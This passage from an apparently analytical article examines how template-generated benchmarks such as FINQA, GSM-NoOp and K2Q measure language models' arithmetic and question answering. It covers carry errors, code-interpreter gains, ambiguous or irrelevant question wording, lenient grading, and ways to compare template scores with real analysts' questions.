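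Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro without code. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. In a close carry error, it carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, it might answer 89 instead of 79 for 42 + 37. If a model makes this second mistake with probability p at each such column, independently of the others, it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding two 75-digit numbers typically involves 15 such columns, so an error rate of 1% per column would cut accuracy to 86%. Adding two three-digit revenue figures gives the model far fewer chances to make this mistake.

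Newer models do much better when they can write out their working. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each answer could take up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three models' errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, far longer than anything in an annual report. Five open-weight models scored lower, between 149 and 199, mostly because they ran out of tokens on long problems.

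Only six months earlier, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported that frontier models stayed above 50% on multiplication up to 8 digits and that every model failed at 15 digits. The newer models and the large token allowance probably both contributed to the difference. However, Mohsenvand's comparison doesn't include division, the most common operation in *FINQA*, so it is strong evidence that current models can subtract 500 from 520 but only indirect evidence about the division that follows.

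Small models make many mistakes in multiplication when they answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits to three digits by four, and allowed only ten tokens per answer. The models got between 25.0% and 60.8% right, and accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose.

A loose tolerance would hide many of these mistakes. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. At most 22% of them can have been off by more than 5%, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.1%. A grader with *FinChain*'s 5% tolerance would therefore accept at least 78% of them.

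### What running code changes

A model that can use a code interpreter for arithmetic may still fail to use it or miscopy its result. These two mistakes caused Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors when Bie and colleagues let it run code.

Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, list *FINQA* scores for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex scored 25.6% when it answered directly, 40.4% when it wrote out its steps and 64.5% when it wrote programs for software to run. The 24-point gain from using programs suggests that calculation errors were common, but Codex may also have planned its solutions better in code. The code prompts of Długosz and colleagues similarly helped small models with resampled GSM8K questions.

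In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, Shu, Liu and Xie (2026) report that a system that runs code reduced arithmetic errors on *FINQA* from 208 to 25, or from 38.8% to 9.4% of all errors. These figures imply that other errors also fell, from about 328 to 241, so the system's better search for facts probably helped too. The system answers some questions in text without running code, which may be why some arithmetic errors remain. Errors in extracting data or combining several tables made up 58.5% of the system's remaining errors.

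An interpreter will run a program even if it uses the wrong numbers or operations. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, trained a small model to write Python for questions from TAT-QA, a dataset of financial tables and text. The model answered 87.00% of 831 test questions correctly. Of the 108 errors, 54 had only the wrong value, 22 had only the wrong scale (such as thousands instead of millions), and 32 had both wrong or gave no usable answer. The interpreter did all the calculating, so the errors must have causes other than calculation.

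Khatuya and colleagues built a system that picks out relevant facts from a *FINQA* page and then has GPT-4 write a program, which software runs. It scored 75.32%. They reviewed 100 wrong answers and attributed 9% to failing to retrieve the right facts, 7% to a faulty question or answer key, and the rest to logical errors.

The "logical" label covers more than wrong operations. One question asks for the variation in lease obligations, which fell from 148 to 124 million dollars. The program returned −24, but the answer key has 24, so the reviewers counted a logical error. Many analysts would accept either answer. The label also includes answers in the wrong format, and possibly cases where GPT-4 took the wrong number from correctly retrieved facts. The true share of wrong operations is therefore probably well below 84%.

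Faulty answer keys may also be more common than the review suggests. Tang and colleagues corrected 6.9% of the answers in the Python version of *FINQA*. If the same share of the 1,147 test questions had wrong keys, about 79 questions would be affected. If this system answered all of them correctly, they would still be marked wrong and would make up about 28% of its 283 errors, compared with the 7% in the review.

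Even with code execution, the same system's accuracy fell as the gold programs got longer, from 80.58% on questions with one step to 72.61% with two and 52.38% with more than two. Since the interpreter does the arithmetic in every case, most of this drop must come from having more values to find and more operations to choose.

A model with guaranteed exact arithmetic can still give wrong answers, because the guarantee doesn't cover turning a word problem into the right calculation. Mohsenvand trained a small model to calculate digit by digit and verified every possible step, so its sums and products are exact at any length. A version that uses this method in conversation scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on new grade-school word problems.

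### Choosing a test of arithmetic ability

| Setting | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| A bare calculation, answer only | Arithmetic without written working |
| A bare calculation with written working but no tools | Arithmetic carried out step by step |
| A question with the correct values supplied, no tools | Choosing the operations and calculating |
| The same question with a code interpreter | Choosing the operations and expressing them as code |
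| The full report, no tools | The whole task unaided |
| The full report with a code interpreter | The whole task with reliable arithmetic available |

The model's score with the full report and a code interpreter, which still reflects reading errors, is the relevant one for a company that plans to let the model run code on its accounts. Unaided arithmetic matters more if the model will write summaries and calculate percentages in them without running code.

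## How template wording limits what a score means

A model can find the right values, calculate correctly and still be marked wrong because it interpreted the question differently from the builder. The gold program shows only that 4.0% is the right answer to the revenue question as the builder read it. Suppose the report also states that 10 million of the 2024 revenue came from a company acquired that year. Analysts often exclude revenue from acquisitions and call the result organic growth, which here is (510 − 500) ÷ 500, or 2.0%. Because the question is loosely worded, 2.0% is a defensible answer, but the grader will mark it wrong.

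This problem matters most for the irrelevant-clause test, which people often cite as evidence that language models can't reason.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp by extending their GSM8K templates with remarks that seem relevant but require no operation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis in total, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

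All 25 models scored lower with the added remarks. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Standard versions | With an irrelevant remark | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

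The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's, in percentage points. It seems to be measured from the model's score on the original GSM8K questions, which was 83.7% on the full test set.

The researchers also tried adding different solved examples to the prompt to help the models. In one version, all eight examples were variants of the test question without the remark. Scores stayed low for some models, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. The low scores are poor evidence of a reasoning failure, because a reader who has seen eight versions without the remark might well conclude that the remark is supposed to matter. In the other version, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp questions, and every solution ignored the remark. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These results are stronger evidence, since the examples show that such remarks should be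 ignored, but both models are small.

In another printed failure, Liam buys school supplies at prices that add up to $291, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. No sensible reading supports this answer. The question says that the prices are current, and if they had been last year's, the total now would be higher than $291.

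In the other, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer key is presumably $60, the difference for the whole purchase. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Donating a loaf doesn't change what it cost, but the question makes the donation a condition, so a reader could reasonably think it affects the answer.

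### The 2026 replication

A replication in March 2026 tested whether ambiguity like this explains the drop. The original remarks were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 1,000 questions (ten instances of each of the 100 templates), using the three published examples as a guide. Removing malformed remarks left 945. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then judged whether each remark was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5, the main auditor, accepted 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as irrelevant.

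One accepted remark offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more, but the question is about a smaller purchase. Another says four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. A rejected remark says three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the correct total.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions in the original format. On the unaudited set, their scores fell by an amount similar to the original drop. On the accepted remarks, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the replication, the models were making a reasonable guess that the extra information mattered.

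This is good evidence that a clearly irrelevant remark does little harm for these three models. With 117 questions and a score near 95%, the standard error is at least 2 points, so the test could miss a drop of a few points but not a 30-point drop.

The auditors' agreement was low (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This matters less because much of the disagreement came from GPT-5.5 being stricter, keeping 12% of the remarks while Opus kept 36%. If κ measures agreement on whether to keep each remark, these figures imply that Opus kept nearly nine in ten of the remarks GPT-5.5 kept. The score drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept, about 340 questions.

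What this means for the original result is less clear, because the new remarks may be more ambiguous than the old ones, and a similar drop doesn't prove that the two sets are alike. Using models as auditors also creates a problem. If both the auditor and the tested models tend to treat any plausible number as important, the auditor would label such remarks ambiguous and the tested models would act on them. Filtering would then remove the drop even if people had no difficulty with the wording. Asking people to answer the 945 questions would separate the two explanations, since the fault is in the question if most people also subtract the small kiwis.

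### Remarks with no possible use

A remark can contain a number without suggesting any calculation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.7, and people checked a random subset. For comparison, it added two kinds of filler, one that reused the same numbers in purely descriptive remarks and one with no digits.

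The numerical filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when models wrote out their steps and by 6.7 points when they answered directly. These drops were about half and two-thirds, respectively, of those caused by the GSM-NoOp remarks, which implies that the remarks lowered accuracy by around 10 points in both cases. Filler without digits had no measurable effect.

Ambiguity can't easily explain the drop from numerical filler, so some of the models' sensitivity to irrelevant numbers is a real weakness. The extra drop from GSM-NoOp remarks could come from either ambiguity or distraction. The total drop of about 10 points is much smaller than most of the drops in 2024.

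An obviously irrelevant remark can make a problem read strangely. *DIMSUM* (2025) avoided GSM-IC, an earlier benchmark with irrelevant clauses, for this reason. One GSM-IC problem describes Lucy's bank balance, a deposit and a withdrawal, then mentions her brother's shoe size, which is clearly irrelevant to the calculation but also unnatural in the problem. A remark that fits the story is more realistic, but it also gives the reader more reason to use it in the calculation.

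### When a careful reader would object

Some questions have no sensible numerical answer. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five models on ordinary word problems and on problems whose context makes the obvious calculation doubtful or meaningless. OpenAI's o3 gave an acceptable answer in all 240 attempts at 48 problems from mathematics education. On nonsensical problems, the models declined to answer in about a third of cases, and o3 solved 29% as if they made sense.

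A template benchmark can give credit for an answer that overlooks an error in the question. If a template generates a question about an eight-day week, a model that answers 192 hours gets the mark, and one that points out the error without giving a number doesn't. To test whether models detect such errors, a builder needs a separate correct answer, such as "the question is inconsistent", and a grader that accepts it.

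### Questions with two correct answers

If a question has two reasonable readings, a benchmark builder can reword it, remove it or accept both answers. Zhu and colleagues accept both answers for seven of the 60 *NumTrace* questions about the combined holdings of affiliated investment managers. In these seven, the filings don't make clear whether one set of holdings belongs to the group. The reference total excludes that set, but the scorer also accepts the total that includes it.

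When only the main answer was accepted, the share of numbers that models linked to the right company, item, period and unit changed by at most 0.5 points across the benchmark. The listed alternatives therefore matter little to the scores, but an answer based on a reading that the builders never considered is still marked wrong.

The templates avoid other ambiguities by spelling out their definitions. For example, a question about a manager's three largest positions includes instructions for adding up the rows for each security and leaving out options. This makes the answer much easier to check, though an analyst would probably just ask a colleague for the "top three holdings".

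Questions about medical records show how common ambiguity can be when the wording leaves out detail. In *Uncertainty-Aware Text-to-Program for Question Answering on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2022) hand-labelled the ambiguity of an existing dataset's test questions, which software had generated from templates and medical experts had reworded. Out of roughly 1,000 questions, 174 were mildly ambiguous, a category that includes typing errors, and 49 were highly ambiguous. One highly ambiguous question asks for a patient's "icd9 code", which could mean the code for a diagnosis or for a procedure. The database program uses only one of these meanings, so a model is marked wrong if it uses the other.

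They also trained five models to write the programs and measured how uncertain the models were about each part of a program. High uncertainty often indicated an ambiguous question, but sometimes the question was clear but hard for the model. A benchmark builder could therefore use this method to choose questions for human review, but not to decide which ones to delete.

### One question pattern or many

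A simple way to turn annotated documents into questions is with a single pattern, "What is the value for the {key}?" For the running example, this gives "What is the value for the revenue?", which doesn't say which year. *What is the value of {templates}?* (Zmigrod, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) compares this pattern with more varied templates. Its collection, K2Q, draws on five sets of annotated documents: television advertising records, receipts, invoices, British charity reports and registration forms for foreign agents. Three researchers wrote 138 templates, which produced more than 300,000 questions about 12,000 documents. Most questions ask for a value printed in the document, and the rest have yes-or-no answers.

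The templates can use one annotation to identify another, as in "How much did the charity with number 1154288 earn annually in British pounds?" If two items on a receipt both cost $10, the software doesn't generate the question "Which item cost $10?" This removes an ambiguity, but it also removes a question that a person might ask and that can be answered by naming both items.

Three validators found problems in 24 of about 435 sampled questions (5.52%). Twelve of the problems came from the original annotations, six from cleaning up the text, five from the templates and one from another cause. The validators looked for grammar and data errors and didn't answer the questions independently, so the low error rate for templates doesn't show that readers would agree on what the questions mean.

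The main experiment trained three models on one kind of question and tested them on both. The training sets were of similar size. Averaged over the five document sets, the scores on questions that ask for a value were:

| Model | Varied test, trained on single pattern | Varied test, trained on varied | Single-pattern test, trained on single pattern | Single-pattern test, trained on varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
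| Donut | 37.1 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Pix2Struct | 58.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 40.0 |
| DocLLM | 70.5 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 83.1 |

Zmigrod and colleagues conclude that varied templates make models more robust to new wording. The results for DocLLM, the largest of the three models, support this. It lost 13.7 points on the varied test after single-pattern training, but only 3.4 points on the single-pattern test after varied training. Donut and Pix2Struct showed the reverse, losing more after varied training. The published comparison makes varied training appear to help them too, because it includes yes-or-no questions. Single-pattern training contains none of these, so both models' near-zero scores on them reflect a missing question type rather than an effect of wording.

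The scoring method is also lenient with numbers. It counts how many characters must change to correct the model's answer, and gives partial credit if that is fewer than half of them. An answer of 500 instead of 520 scores 0.67. When DocLLM read the registration number 6278 as 6228, it scored 0.75. Partial credit makes sense for a misspelled name, but not for a figure in a company's accounts.

Errors on the charity reports included wrong values that appear elsewhere in the document and near-copies of printed text. Donut and Pix2Struct, which read the page as an image, made many near-copy errors, while DocLLM, which gets the recognised text as input, made few. Other errors had different causes. In one case, the annotation contained a stray slash before a person's name, so DocLLM's answer without the slash counted as an error. In another, DocLLM named an organisation that appeared only in a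 training document.

### Questions nobody would ask

Template questions can be unrealistic even when their wording varies. Kim and colleagues built 168,574 training questions from eight basic templates by choosing values at random from a medical database, and they note that many of the questions are unlikely to come up in practice. One example is a question about how many patients have "engl" as their language and a lab test value of 4.7k/ul. The program for that question may be flawless, but a model's success on it is little evidence of whether the model can help a doctor.

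Zmigrod and colleagues measured realism by training a small language model, GPT-2, on one set of questions and testing how well it predicted questions written by people. They reported *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On one human-written set, DUDE, perplexity was 1,593 after training on the single pattern, 230 after training on K2Q and 45 after training on a different human-written set. K2Q's varied templates are therefore much closer to human questions than the single pattern is, but still far from them. Some of the remaining gap may come from the documents' different subjects rather than the style of the questions.

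Rewording a question is easier than writing a new kind of question. If a benchmark has no template for organic growth, which excludes growth from acquisitions, it can't show whether a model would notice that an acquisition had raised a company's revenue. Templates test only the operations their writers thought of, and writers tend to think of operations that are easy to program.

### Comparing templates with real questions

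A builder can measure the gap with a sample of questions that people have actually asked, such as an analyst team's requests over a month:

1. Collect the questions without looking at the templates, and keep the unclear ones.
2. Have two people match each question to a template that needs the same operations, or mark it as uncovered.
3. Have at least two careful readers answer each question independently, without seeing the key. Do the same for a sample of template questions.
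4. Compare how often the readers disagree in the two sets.
5. Run the same models on both sets, using the same documents where possible.

The second step lets us reweight the template scores. If q is the share of real questions of a given type, and a is the model's accuracy on that type, the model's expected accuracy on real questions is the sum of q × a over all types. For a type that no template covers, a could be anything from 0 to 1.

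Suppose half of analysts' questions require looking up one figure, 30% require calculating a percentage change, and 20% match no template. A model that gets 98% of the lookups and 90% of the percentage changes right scores 94% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. On the analysts' questions, the two covered types contribute 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.76, so the model's accuracy could be from 76% to 96%. Narrowing this range would require testing the model on the uncovered questions. The range also assumes that the model does equally well on template questions and real questions of the same type.

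K2Q shows that this assumption can fail badly. On the charity reports, the document model mPLUG-DocOwl 1.5-Chat scored 71.8 with the single pattern, while GPT-4 scored 38.7. On varied questions that ask for a value, the two were nearly level, at 64.9 and 65.7. The developers of mPLUG-DocOwl had used the single pattern to build training data, and some of the K2Q document sets were part of its training, so familiarity probably helped it. Anyone choosing between these two models for questions from real users would learn little from the single-pattern scores.
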